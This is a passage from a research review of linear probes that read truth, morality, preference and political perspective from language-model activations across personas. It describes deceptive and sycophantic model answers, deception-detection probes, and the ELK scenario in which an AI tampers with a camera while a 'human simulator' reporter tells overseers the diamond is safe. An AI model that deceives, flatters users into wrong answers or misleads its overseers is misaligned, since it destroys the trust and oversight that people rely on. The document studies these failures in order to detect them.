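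Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes/no questions twice, once as the default assistant and once as the persona, for a total of 8,916 responses. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and incorrectly as the persona.

The first test of the probes was on-policy, meaning that each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. All the true answers followed "You are a helpful assistant" and all the false ones followed a persona prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the prompt. In shared-persona prefill, both answers to a question follow the same persona prompt. For example, the flat-earther's prompt comes before both "the Earth is a globe" and "the Earth is flat". Any difference in score between the two must therefore come from the answers.

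Von Klinski and colleagues also built three tests in which the truth always conflicts with some other property:

- In the likelihood test, the model sees a quiz in which wrong answers earn points, which makes the next wrong answer more probable than the right one.
- In the persona-belief test, the model plays characters like the one who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13.
- In the compliance test, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The right answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and a wrong one as "[11]".

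An AUROC near 0 on one of these tests means the probe ranks answers by the competing property, or by something correlated with it. The results below are for Llama.

| Probe's training data | On-policy | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
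| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The "Did you lie?" probe from Cooney and colleagues reads the model's reply to that question after each answer. It scored well on-policy, at 0.901, but fell to 0.328 under the shared persona prompt, meaning it ranked the persona's falsehoods above true answers in about two out of three comparisons. The same probe scored 0.991 when both answers followed the assistant prompt, so moving answers away from their original prompts does not fully explain the drop.

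On Llama, this probe was probably tracking whether the model did as it was told. In the other columns, it usually favored the answer that obeyed the instruction, and hardly ever the more probable answer or the one that matched the private belief of Nora, a character in the persona-belief test. A flat-earther prompt tells the model to talk like a flat-earther, which would explain why the probe appears to adopt the flat-earther's view.

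The tests don't fully explain the failures, though. The DolusChat probe did even worse on compliance, at 0.032, yet its score barely changed under the shared persona prompt, from 0.906 to 0.901. Using the right brackets may be a poor proxy for staying in character. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests with scores of at least 0.990 but scored 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other properties they haven't found.

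### Training on answers that break the instruction

The new probe in the last row is also an ordinary logistic regression. Its training data contain simple statements, their negations, and forced-opposite questions. In one forced-opposite question, the system prompt instructs the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert each answer in turn and label "Yes" as honest and "No" as deceptive. "No" is the compliant answer and has more than 99% of the probability, so a probe that relied on compliance or likelihood would get these items wrong.

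Von Klinski and colleagues added the changes one at a time, which helps show where the improvement came from. They started with the plain-text probe on Llama and moved the reading from the last word of the statement to the marker that ends the model's turn, which raised the AUROC under the shared persona prompt from 0.607 to 0.898. Chat formatting lowered it slightly to 0.885, and forced-opposite questions then raised it to 0.975. The forced-opposite questions made a much bigger difference on the compliance test, where they raised the score from 0.105 to 1.000. They also seem to matter more on Gemma 4, where the chat-format probe without them scored 0.215 under the shared persona prompt and the new probe scored 0.988.

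The perfect scores for likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, since the training data were designed to produce them. The perfect score on persona belief is better evidence that the probe generalises, because none of the training items involved a character with a private opinion. On Gemma 3, however, the DolusChat probe beat the new probe under the shared persona prompt by 0.934 to 0.900, and the new probe scored only 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard. On every model, the new probe did worst on fictional worlds. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest this is because text describes these worlds in such detail that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real one.

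The bigger problem for opinion questions is labeling the answers. In a forced-opposite item about the symbol for oxygen, the researcher can mark "Yes" as honest even when the prompt demands "No", because everybody agrees on the symbol. "Is method A more promising than method B?" has no agreed answer, so the researcher can't label it the same way.

As a possible substitute, which von Klinski and colleagues did not test, researchers could label the items with the default assistant's own answers. If the assistant prefers method A in repeated samples, they would instruct it to choose B and still label A as honest. The resulting probe should be less likely to track the instruction or the answer's likelihood. Because its labels come from the assistant, it would measure default belief rather than truth, and where the assistant agrees with the majority, the labels would fit perceived consensus equally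 well.

The alternative is to train the probe on facts and hope that it generalizes. All the evidence for the new probe comes from questions on which the assistant was right. Its default belief always matched the truth, so the tests can't show which of the two the probe would track if they differed.

### Truth directions that move with context

All of this assumes that the direction separating true from false stays the same when the persona changes. Von Klinski and colleagues cite two studies that cast doubt on this. Schouten and colleagues (2025) found that truth representations depend on context, and Lampinen and colleagues (2026) found that they can drift very far over a conversation.

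A little geometry shows why this matters. Let d be the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, and let w be the probe's weights. The average gap between the probe's raw scores for true and false statements is

gap = |w| × |d| × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and d. If the direction turns by 60 degrees, the gap is half as large. At 90 degrees the gap disappears, and at 120 degrees it is half its original size but reversed. The probe now tends to rank false statements above true ones, even though the two groups are as far apart as before.

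Something similar happens when a model is told to lie. *Representations in Motion* (2026) finds that the direction separating true statements from false ones begins, in the middle layers, to turn away from the position it has when the model answers honestly. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) measures a similar angle when context is added to a prompt. It also reports that pushing activations along the truth direction changed the answers of most models in almost every case, with or without the added context. The direction therefore has some influence on these models' output both before and after it turns.

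The direction also changes from layer to layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares two directions, one that separates true from false in all sentences and one that reverses when a sentence contains "not". At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general one for about 10%. By the middle layers, the general direction accounted for more. A probe from an early layer may therefore detect little more than whether a sentence is affirmative or negative. Researchers could easily miss this on opinion questions, because they have no answer key for checking the probe's output on a sentence like "zoos are not wrong".

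Because probe directions can move during fine-tuning, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. At layer 56 of Llama, the cosine between the old and new probes' weights was 0.58 for emergent misalignment and averaged 0.40 for character training. But a new probe may track a different property from the old one, as Jayabahu's results of 0.080 and 0.986 illustrate, so comparing the two probes' readings is more informative than using either alone.

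The emergent misalignment result holds with both probes, with a lift for denials of atrocities of +0.29 with the new probe and +0.48 with the old one. The character training result is more fragile. The gap was +0.201 with the new probe and +0.04 with the old one, but +0.39 when Sturgeon and colleagues kept the old direction and recalculated the averages that define 0 and 1. The persona's beliefs seem to have moved towards "true", but the size of the shift depends heavily on the calibration.

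### Reading the speaker instead of the claim

Researchers can also measure the persona itself. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, asked Llama 3.2 3B to play eight deceptive characters (such as a spin doctor), seven honest ones (such as a fact checker), and a default assistant. They averaged the activations from each character's replies to get one vector per persona, subtracted the overall average, and used PCA to find the main directions along which the personas differ. The first direction separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones, with the assistant near the honest group. They did the same for sycophancy, using characters such as a flatterer and a blunt adviser.

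They then reduced each activation to its position along the first three directions and trained probes on those three numbers. Across five deception and five sycophancy datasets, these probes usually did better than ordinary ones when trained and tested on different datasets, though some did worse when trained and tested on the same one. Both results would make sense if a probe with only three inputs is less able to fit the quirks of one dataset. Mahadik and Skapars found broadly similar results on Llama 3 8B, but did not test larger models.

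These probes detect deceptive or sycophantic behaviour, not whether a claim is true. A sincere flat-earther and a sincere astronomer might well get similar honesty scores while contradicting each other. Persona coordinates are therefore unlikely to reveal which answer the model favours on an opinion question. They might still help to show which persona is answering, for example if the activations behind "method A is more promising" lie close to the flatterer's and far from the default assistant's.

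## Probe readings on political and moral questions under different personas

On factual questions, a truth probe mostly keeps scoring a claim as false while the model plays someone who believes it. Results on political and moral questions have been different. When Kozlowski and colleagues gave a model a one-sentence political persona, their probes' scores on disputed claims moved towards that persona's side.

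### Three probes and two political personas

The system prompt asked the model to respond as "an American liberal Democrat" or as "an American conservative Republican". For comparison, the researchers also left it empty, as it had been when they trained the probes. They built three kinds of probe for truth and three for morality:

- The linear probe is an ordinary logistic regression on all of Llama 3.1 8B's activations at one layer.
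- The sparse-autoencoder probe uses only eight features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once.
- The word probe compares the activations with the model's representations of chosen words, such as "true" and "accurate" against "false" and "mistaken".

The word probe guards against the known risk that learned probes pick up incidental differences in vocabulary between the true and false training statements.

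With no system prompt, the truth probes classified 94–99% of ordinary held-out statements correctly, and the morality probes about 99% of ordinary actions. Accuracy stayed high under both personas, except that the sparse-autoencoder truth probe fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

The 360 disputed truth claims covered 12 topics, and the 300 disputed actions covered 30. Both sets came in opposing pairs, with one item that liberals were expected to endorse and one that conservatives were expected to endorse. Compared with no persona, the liberal persona raised the median score for liberal truth claims from 86% to 98% on the linear probe and from 68% to 75% on the sparse-autoencoder probe. The conservative persona lowered it to well below 50% on all three probes.

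Conservative truth claims scored higher under the conservative persona than under the liberal one, but many still scored as untrue. Kozlowski and colleagues point out that this matches the model's behaviour, since it rarely denies climate change even when playing a conservative. Scores reversed more clearly on moral questions. Depending on the probe, the median score for conservative stances was 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and 67% to 97% under the conservative one.

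A persona could shift all of a probe's scores up or down, as chat formatting does, but that can't explain these results. Let s be 1 for a liberal claim and −1 for a conservative one, and let p be 1 for the liberal persona and −1 for the conservative one. Write the probe's score as

σ(c + a·s + d·p + m·s·p),

where d is a general effect of the persona and m is an effect of the claim matching the persona. Moving from the conservative persona to the liberal one changes the sum inside the brackets by 2d + 2m for liberal claims and by 2d − 2m for conservative ones. Liberal claims rose and conservative claims fell, so m must be larger than the size of d. The persona's main effect on the probe is therefore to favour claims that match it.

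The researchers repeated the linear-probe and word-probe tests on seven more models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They tested for significance by swapping the persona labels of whole topics at a time, which is stricter than treating 360 related statements as independent. The only significant difference opposite to the expected direction was in Gemma 3 4B, where the linear truth probe scored conservative claims higher under the liberal persona. In all the models, the gap between personas was close to zero in early layers and appeared about 40–50% of the way through the network.

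### How a persona rearranges concepts

Kozlowski and colleagues attribute the shift to a change in how the model relates concepts to one another. They represent a concept such as good–bad as an axis, computed as the average difference between the activations for ten pairs of opposite words. The cosine between two axes measures how closely the concepts align.

With no system prompt, the liberal–conservative axis and the good–bad axis are nearly unrelated. Under the liberal persona, "liberal" aligns with "good" (cosine 0.39), while under the conservative persona it aligns with "bad" (cosine −0.47 with "good"). The same reversal appears across 9,493 common words. Words that lean "liberal" also lean "good" under the liberal persona (correlation 0.75), while words that lean "conservative" also lean "good" under the conservative persona (correlation 0.79).

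This would produce the matching effect in the formula, because the same claim can lie towards "good" or "bad" depending on the persona. The cosines alone don't establish that a fixed probe's reading will change, because the researchers extracted both axes again for each persona. The probe results also show that the activations for a disputed claim move relative to a fixed direction.

The rearrangement also resembles the differences between real liberal and conservative writing. The researchers trained two simple word-embedding models, which place words near each other when they occur in similar contexts, one on liberal text and one on conservative text, with about 69 million words each. The differences between the two models correlated at 0.67 with the differences between Llama's two personas. A probe that follows the conservative persona is therefore probably following something like the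 typical conservative writer in the training data.

To test whether the geometry affects output, the researchers pushed activations along one axis and measured how the model's ratings changed on another, such as whether a push towards "feminine" made the model rate words as more "good". Each persona's own cosines predicted these side effects better than the other persona's did, with correlations of 0.59 against 0.44 for the liberal and 0.74 against 0.57 for the conservative. The advantage is moderate, and much of the geometry is common to both personas.

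### Probes for political perspective

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, trained probes to read political perspective directly. They asked three models with about 7 billion parameters to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians. They then fitted probes to the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score. Political scientists calculate this score from voting records, and it runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

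The best single probe on Llama 2 ranked politicians left out of its training data, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.854 with their true order. Probes trained on shuffled scores reached only about 0.15. The model could have memorised the politicians' scores, so Kim and colleagues applied the 32 best probes, without retraining, to statements the model attributed to 400 news outlets. The probes' combined prediction still had a correlation of 0.798 with an independent rating of each outlet's slant.

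These probes read the perspective expressed in the text at that point. When a model with no political persona wrote a balanced essay on immigration, a probe gave liberal readings where the essay listed the benefits and conservative readings where it listed the problems. The model's own view presumably did not change between the two paragraphs.

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) uses the same Llama 3.1 8B that Kozlowski's team studied. It reports a direction in the model's activations that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from those by Democrats, with an AUROC of 0.945. Shifting the activations along this direction changed the model's conclusions. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage when shifted left and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when shifted right.

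A truth probe that contained some of this partisan direction would score one party's claims higher under every persona, which is the a·s term in the formula. The matching effect needs a representation of whether the claim and the persona are on the same side, and neither partisan probe was built to measure that. A single left–right axis may also be too coarse to capture it. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that single-axis analyses can confound different political concepts. A persona could, for example, be conservative about taxes and liberal about abortion.

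### A reading taken just before the reply

The truth and morality probes read activations at the last token before the model starts its reply, when it may already have prepared to agree or disagree. An assistant normally agrees with true statements and corrects false ones, so the model's upcoming agreement fits the training labels as well as truth does. If a probe had learned to detect this agreement, a conservative persona would lower the score of a liberal claim simply because the model was about to dispute it.

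The word probe rules out many accidental effects of vocabulary, but it doesn't remove this problem, because a model about to reply "that's correct" might well have activations resembling its representation of "correct".

Persona role-play changes what models say about morality. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave 15 models a standard questionnaire on moral values under many personas. The personas shifted the answers by similar amounts across models, with the most susceptible model only 1.6 times as susceptible as the least. If a probe predicts the model's answer, its reading should therefore change with the persona in most models.

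In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used yes/no questions to find an "ethics" direction in Gemma 3 27B. They then told the model that it was opposite day and that it should reverse its answers. After a few examples, the ethics readings reversed too. The instruction didn't give the model a character with different morals, so a change in the expected answer alone can reverse a moral probe's reading.

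Some evidence suggests that the probe readings reflect more than the coming reply. Lampinen and colleagues retrained their factuality probe with opposite-day examples included, so it had to identify the factual answer even when the model was supposed to give the opposite one. Its readings still reversed on relevant questions during a conversation in which the model claimed spiritual powers. Kozlowski's team also found that the rearrangement of concepts extended beyond the last token. When they averaged over all tokens after the system prompt, the differences between personas had nearly the same pattern (a correlation of 0.95) but were about half as large. They checked this for single words, not disputed claims.

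A more direct test would keep the persona and the claim but ask for a reply that neither agrees nor disagrees, such as a French translation of the claim. If the gap between personas disappears, the probe was probably reading the planned response. If it remains, the persona seems to affect how the model represents the claim itself.

It is also unclear what kind of acceptability the morality probe detects. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes moral content from normative judgment in general, which includes judgments of prudence and manners. Lying to a supervisor about being sick is both dishonest and risky, so a probe trained on such examples might respond to the dishonesty or the risk. Similarly, a conservative persona that approves of owning a gun may be judging it morally permissible or just sensible. Adding examples of actions that are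 unwise but harmless to others would help separate moral judgments from prudential ones.

### The partisan labels and the lean without a persona

A language model, GPT-5-mini, labelled which side of each disputed pair was the liberal one. Kozlowski and colleagues treat these labels as hypotheses. Random labelling errors would mix the two groups and make the difference between personas look smaller, so they are unlikely to have created it. A bigger risk is that GPT-5-mini and Llama have learned the same stereotypes. The result would then apply to a stereotypical conservative, but would be weak evidence of how Llama represents the views most conservatives hold, which a survey could measure.

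The labels also overlap with the truth, because on topics such as climate change the side that GPT-5-mini assigned to liberals is sometimes the side with better evidence. The score of 86% for liberal claims with no persona could therefore reflect the truth of the claims, the default assistant's political opinions, or a perceived consensus. Testing false claims that are popular among liberals would help separate these explanations, because a probe for truth should score them low.

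Llama's behaviour matches the probe's readings. Without a system prompt, it tends to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones. But this match doesn't show whose view the probe reads. A chat model without a system prompt still speaks as the default assistant, and if the probe reads the planned reply, it will necessarily match that reply.

Training for truthfulness may contribute to the lean. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score a chat model's replies during post-training, on several popular truthfulness datasets. The resulting models tended to favour left-leaning statements. A probe trained on similar facts might acquire the same association, although the study did not test probes.

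Llama still gave some partisan answers after Tam removed a partisan direction from its activations. It described Bernie Sanders neutrally but called Medicare for All a step back for patient care, and some completions on other topics still leaned left. Tam suggests that the model may represent partisanship along several directions or restore it in later layers. The model may have no setting in which its opinions are free of any perspective.

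### Preference probes across personas

A probe trained on the assistant's own choices instead of on facts might be expected to keep tracking the assistant's preferences when the model adopts another persona. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They repeatedly offered each model two tasks and recorded which it chose. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, which is higher the more reliably the model picks that task over others. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activations at the end of the task prompt.

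The probe was trained only on the default assistant, but its scores partly tracked other personas. The test paired harmful replies with harmless ones on the same topic. On Gemma, the harmful reply scored 4.52 lower than the harmless one under the assistant and 1.15 higher under an evil persona. A probe on a separate text-embedding model, which represents what a text is about, scored the harmless reply higher in both cases, so the topic and wording alone don't seem to explain the reversal.

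They also measured how well the probe predicted the evil persona's choices among ordinary tasks. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the assistant's, so a probe that always tracked the assistant's preferences should do worse than chance. Instead, the probe's readings correlated at 0.243 with the evil persona's utilities. This is good evidence that the probe doesn't simply track the assistant's preferences, but its readings account for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities.

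Gilg and colleagues put first-person political opinions in the model's side of the conversation and prompted the model to be a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican. The persona reversed which side the probe scored higher on Qwen, but on Gemma it only narrowed the gap, and one persona prompt had a larger effect than the other. These results are less uniform than those for truth and morality probes, perhaps because this probe was trained on choices between tasks rather than judgments of statements.

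Three results suggest that the probe isn't tracking obedience to the persona prompt. Adding the probe's direction to the activations for a helpful task could make the evil persona choose that task, against its instructions. The probe also predicted the preferences of 11 characters that other researchers had trained into Llama 3.1 8B, which were tested without a persona prompt. When a prompt said that the model loved maths but hated cheese, without saying how to treat maths problems about cheese, the probe tracked how the model resolved the conflict.

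It is less certain that the probe works for every trained character. Probes barely transferred in either direction between the default assistant and a version of Qwen fine-tuned to be a sadist. The researchers suggest that larger models may keep the preferences of different personas more separate. They also looked for a preference shared by all personas, as one might expect if a single agent lay behind them, but found no clear sign of one.

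### Do opinions move more than facts?

Sturgeon and colleagues found that outdated scientific claims mostly stay "false" during role-play. Their study differs in too many ways from the one described here to conclude from the two together that personas change a model's opinions but not its factual judgments.

| | Kozlowski and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Current American disputes | False claims that historical figures would have accepted or rejected |
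| Persona prompt | One sentence | Long description of identity, era, style and limits of knowledge |
| Where the probe reads | Last token before the reply | Last token of the statement |
| Measure | Median probability of "true" or "acceptable" | Change in score compared with claims the persona would reject |
| Main model | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |

Where the probe is read may matter most, since persona effects are largest just before the reply. The size of the effect also depends on whether it is measured in scores or raw sums. Suppose a persona adds 2 to the probe's raw sum for every claim the persona would accept. A disputed claim with a raw sum of 0 goes from a score of 0.50 to 0.88, while a clearly false claim that starts at −4 goes from 0.02 to 0.12. Both raw sums rise by the same amount, but only the disputed claim now appears to be accepted. Comparing raw sums would avoid this.

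As a comparison, the political study also scored ordinary facts under the same prompts and at the same token, and those scores didn't change. But liberals and conservatives agree on these facts. Neither group thinks that *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a romantic comedy, for example. The result therefore doesn't show that the scores would stay the same under a persona who disputes the facts.

Lampinen and colleagues come closer to a fair test because they compared factual questions relevant to a conversation with irrelevant ones. When they replayed a script in which the model describes the power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god, the factuality readings stayed roughly the same for basic science but reversed for questions about chakras. Gemma's own answers changed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 99% to 95% on general facts and from 78% to 0% on chakras. In another script,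 two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings shifted back and forth depending on which side the model was playing.

Factual readings can therefore change a lot when the questions relate to the role. The format also seems to matter, because science-fiction stories on similar themes had much weaker effects than conversations in which the model had apparently made the claims itself. Model size may matter too. The readings changed most in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma and hardly at all in the 4-billion-parameter version.

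A proper comparison of facts and opinions could use a single persona with unusual views on both, such as a man who thinks the moon landings were staged and that labour unions are immoral. The default assistant would need to be equally confident about the claims being compared, and the probe would need to be read both at the end of the statement and just before the reply. If the man's view of the moon landings shifted the probe's reading as much as his view of unions, the claims' relevance to the persona would explain the existing results better than the idea that readings on opinions are inherently easier to shift.

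## Probes that may follow consensus or the answer a user wants

A researcher can add or remove a persona by editing the prompt, but it is much harder to remove what a model has learned from its training text about what most people believe. Because this knowledge is available in every conversation, a probe that tracked the perceived consensus might give similar scores under every prompt, and could easily be mistaken for a probe of the model's own view. A probe that tracked the answer a user wants should be easier to detect, since its scores would change from user to user. However, scores from a probe of the model's own view could also change, because an assistant may have good reasons to change its view after hearing from a user.

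### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show if the system carries out a given plan, and people judge the plan by watching the predicted video. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the camera, could look good to them. But the predictor can't forecast the tampered video correctly unless it represents the tampering in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training another component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

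The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy cases, where people can see what happened and label the answers. Two very different reporters would have the same loss on these cases because they would give the same answers. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's information into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. When a plan makes the video show the diamond in place after it has gone, the direct translator reports that it has gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

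Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong. If both reporters give their chosen answers a probability of 0.99, the human simulator matches every label and has an average logistic loss of about 0.01. The direct translator contradicts the 20 wrong labels, which raises its average loss to about 0.10.

A truth probe is a very simple reporter, so it can become a human simulator only if the model already represents what people would say. This is very likely, because language models learn by predicting what people write.

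The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to its diamond example, discusses one remedy. Training could reward reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state, because a human simulator ignores everything the camera doesn't show. But a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary a lot but be no more honest.

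Whether the diamond is there is a physical fact, but on an opinion question a direct translator may have nothing to translate. Labelling is also a bigger problem there. Farquhar and colleagues point out that nobody has a well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or what they think the model knows.

Most scientists, for example, consider genetically modified food as safe to eat as other food, but much of the public doubts this. Suppose a researcher has 400 statements about food. The public, the specialists and the model give the same answer on 360 of them. The public and the specialists give opposite answers on the other 40, and the model's own assessment matches the specialists on 30 of these and the public on 10. The table shows how many labels each possible probe would match.

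| The probe follows | Labels from the public | Labels from specialists | Disputed statements removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular belief | 400 of 400 | 360 of 400 | 360 of 360 |
| Expert belief | 360 of 400 | 400 of 400 | 360 of 360 |
| The model's own assessment | 370 of 400 | 390 of 400 | 360 of 360 |

With either group's labels, training favours a probe for that group's beliefs over one for the model's own assessment. Better labellers don't solve this, because if the model is right and the specialists are wrong on some of the ten statements, the researcher will count correct scores from the probe for the model's assessment as errors. People who build truth probes usually remove disputed statements, but all three probes then get perfect scores.

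### Likely text, popular belief and expert belief

People often treat the likelihood of a sentence as a rough measure of consensus, but the two can differ a lot. A language model gives a sentence made of tokens t₁, t₂, t₃, … the log-likelihood

log P(sentence) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + log P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) + …

This depends on how often people write such things, how long the sentence is and what came before it. Popular belief is the share of people who would accept the sentence, and expert belief is the share of specialists who would. The entries in the next table are rough judgments, not measurements.

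| Statement | Common as text | Most people accept it | Most experts accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes |
| The Moon is made of cheese | yes | no | no |
| A teaspoon weighs less than a bus | no | yes | yes |
| Sugar makes children hyperactive | yes | yes | no |
| Genetically modified food is as safe as other food | about as common as its denial | no | yes |

Hardly anybody writes that a teaspoon weighs less than a bus, because everybody knows it, but people do write in jokes and children's stories that the Moon is made of cheese. A model can therefore assign a low probability to a sentence and still represent it as something everybody believes. It can also be wrong about the consensus, for example by overestimating how many people distrust genetically modified food, if those who distrust it write about it more than those who eat it without thinking about it.

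A researcher with survey data could estimate how much each quantity contributes to a probe's raw score:

score = c + α × log-likelihood + β × popular share + γ × expert share.

The estimates will be imprecise if the quantities are strongly correlated. Ignoring likelihood, a correlation of r between popular and expert belief multiplies the variance of the estimates of β and γ by 1/(1 − r²). At r = 0.9 this factor is about 5.3, so the researcher needs about five times as many claims to get the same precision as with uncorrelated shares. At r = 0.3 it is only 1.1. A few dozen claims like the last two in the table therefore give more precise estimates than hundreds like the first.

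### Which tests exist and which are missing

There is fairly good evidence that truth probes don't simply track likelihood. Marks and Tegmark's negated sentences separated truth from how probable a sentence is in general. Von Klinski and colleagues' quiz, in which wrong answers earn points, separated truth from how probable an answer is in its context. Neither test separates truth from consensus, because both use facts that nobody disputes, such as that Paris is in France.

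The common misconceptions in TruthfulQA are a closer test of whether a probe follows consensus. One question asks what lies underneath Denver Airport, and a popular wrong answer is a secret military base. On a set of questions whose popular answers are all wrong, a probe that follows popular belief should have an AUROC well below 0.5 for the truth. But Farquhar and colleagues chose each probe's sign by its accuracy, so their TruthfulQA results can't show whether any of their probes had learned the myths. A probe that rated the myth as true 70% of the time would be reported as 70% accurate.

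Even a perfect score on TruthfulQA would not show whether a probe follows truth or expert belief. Sturgeon and colleagues tested their probes on outdated scientific claims that were once expert consensus, and the probes scored them as mostly false. This suggests that the probes don't follow what experts used to think, but they could still follow what experts think now, since today's experts also reject those claims.

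Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs first among the features that may be more salient than truth, but none of their datasets sets popular belief against the correct answer. Nobody seems to have tested truth probes on disputed claims by measuring what share of the public and of specialists accept each claim, then checking which group's views the probe matches better. Another useful test would use questions on which experts have recently changed their minds. If a model's training text contains the new evidence but still mostly repeats the old consensus, the model's own assessment might differ from its representation of the consensus.

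A smaller experiment could use an invented town. The prompt states that nearly all the residents think the old bridge dates from 1890, while the builder's accounts date it to 1912. In other versions, the residents and the accounts swap dates, or both give the same one. With all four combinations, the researcher can measure how much the probe's reading of "the bridge dates from 1890" changes with the residents' opinion and how much it changes with the accounts. A probe that follows consensus should respond mainly to the residents' opinion. This tests only a consensus stated in the prompt, and a model may represent the consensus it learned in training differently.

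Comparing a probe's output with the default assistant's answers won't show whether the probe reads the model's view or a population's, because the two can be the same. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States. Some models trained on human feedback leaned left, and the models reflected the views of some groups, such as people over 65, poorly. An assistant could consistently give the typical answers of one part of the population with no incentive to lie. A probe that matched the assistant's default beliefs would then also match that group's opinions.

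### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with a user, or flattery. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) call a model's agreement with a user's claim sycophantic if the claim is wrong and genuine if it is correct. For example, if a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model replies that it is 5, the agreement is sycophantic. The study includes only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so that ignorance isn't counted as sycophancy.

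An opinion question has no correct answer y*. The natural replacement is y₀, the answer the default assistant gives when the user has expressed no view. Agreement would then be sycophantic if the assistant's answer y matches the user's view c but c ≠ y₀. With this definition, sycophancy can be measured on questions about zoos or the four-day week. However, an assistant that adopts the user's view because the user gave it a good reason would also count as sycophantic.

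*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) warns against relying on a single score for sycophancy. Two models with the same rate of agreement may have different problems, with one seeking approval and the other avoiding conflict. Politeness can also look like sycophancy, and is often harmless.

A user can also make the desired answer obvious without claiming anything. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most sycophantic praise exaggerates the quality of something the user has produced. A user who submits an essay and asks whether it is good has stated no opinion for the model to repeat, but most people would guess that the user hopes the answer is yes. Definitions of sycophancy based on agreement miss this case, which is common for judgments of quality.

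### Where the user's opinion enters

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models of about 7 billion parameters each on MMLU, a large set of four-choice exam questions. In one condition, the user claimed to believe a wrong answer chosen at random. The models selected that answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Not all of this agreement is sycophancy, because a model guessing at random would match the user a quarter of the time.

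They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations at an earlier layer to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. On Llama 3.1 8B, neither the correct answer nor the user's had a clear lead in the first ten layers. Between about layers 16 and 19, the correct answer pulled ahead if the user had given no opinion. If the user had given one, their answer pulled ahead instead, and the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer.

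Wang and colleagues also replaced activations in one run with those from another at layer 32, Llama's last layer. Putting activations from the neutral prompt into the run with the opinion reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. The answer is largely determined by that layer, so the swaps confirm that these activations determine the output but give little information about how the opinion came to affect them.

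Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, looked for an earlier stage. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and kept only science questions that a model answered correctly without the user's opinion but wrongly with it. They added a third prompt, with no opinion, that swaps the letters of two answers. The correct letter might change from D to B, for instance, which gives the model a good reason to change its output. Anything involved in choosing an answer should respond to both the swap and the user's opinion, while anything specific to the opinion should not respond to the swap.

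They replaced activations at the last token with those from the plain prompt, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the original answer returned. Let Δ be the model's output score for its original answer minus that for the changed one. Then

share restored = (Δ after the swap − Δ before it) / (Δ with the plain prompt − Δ before it).

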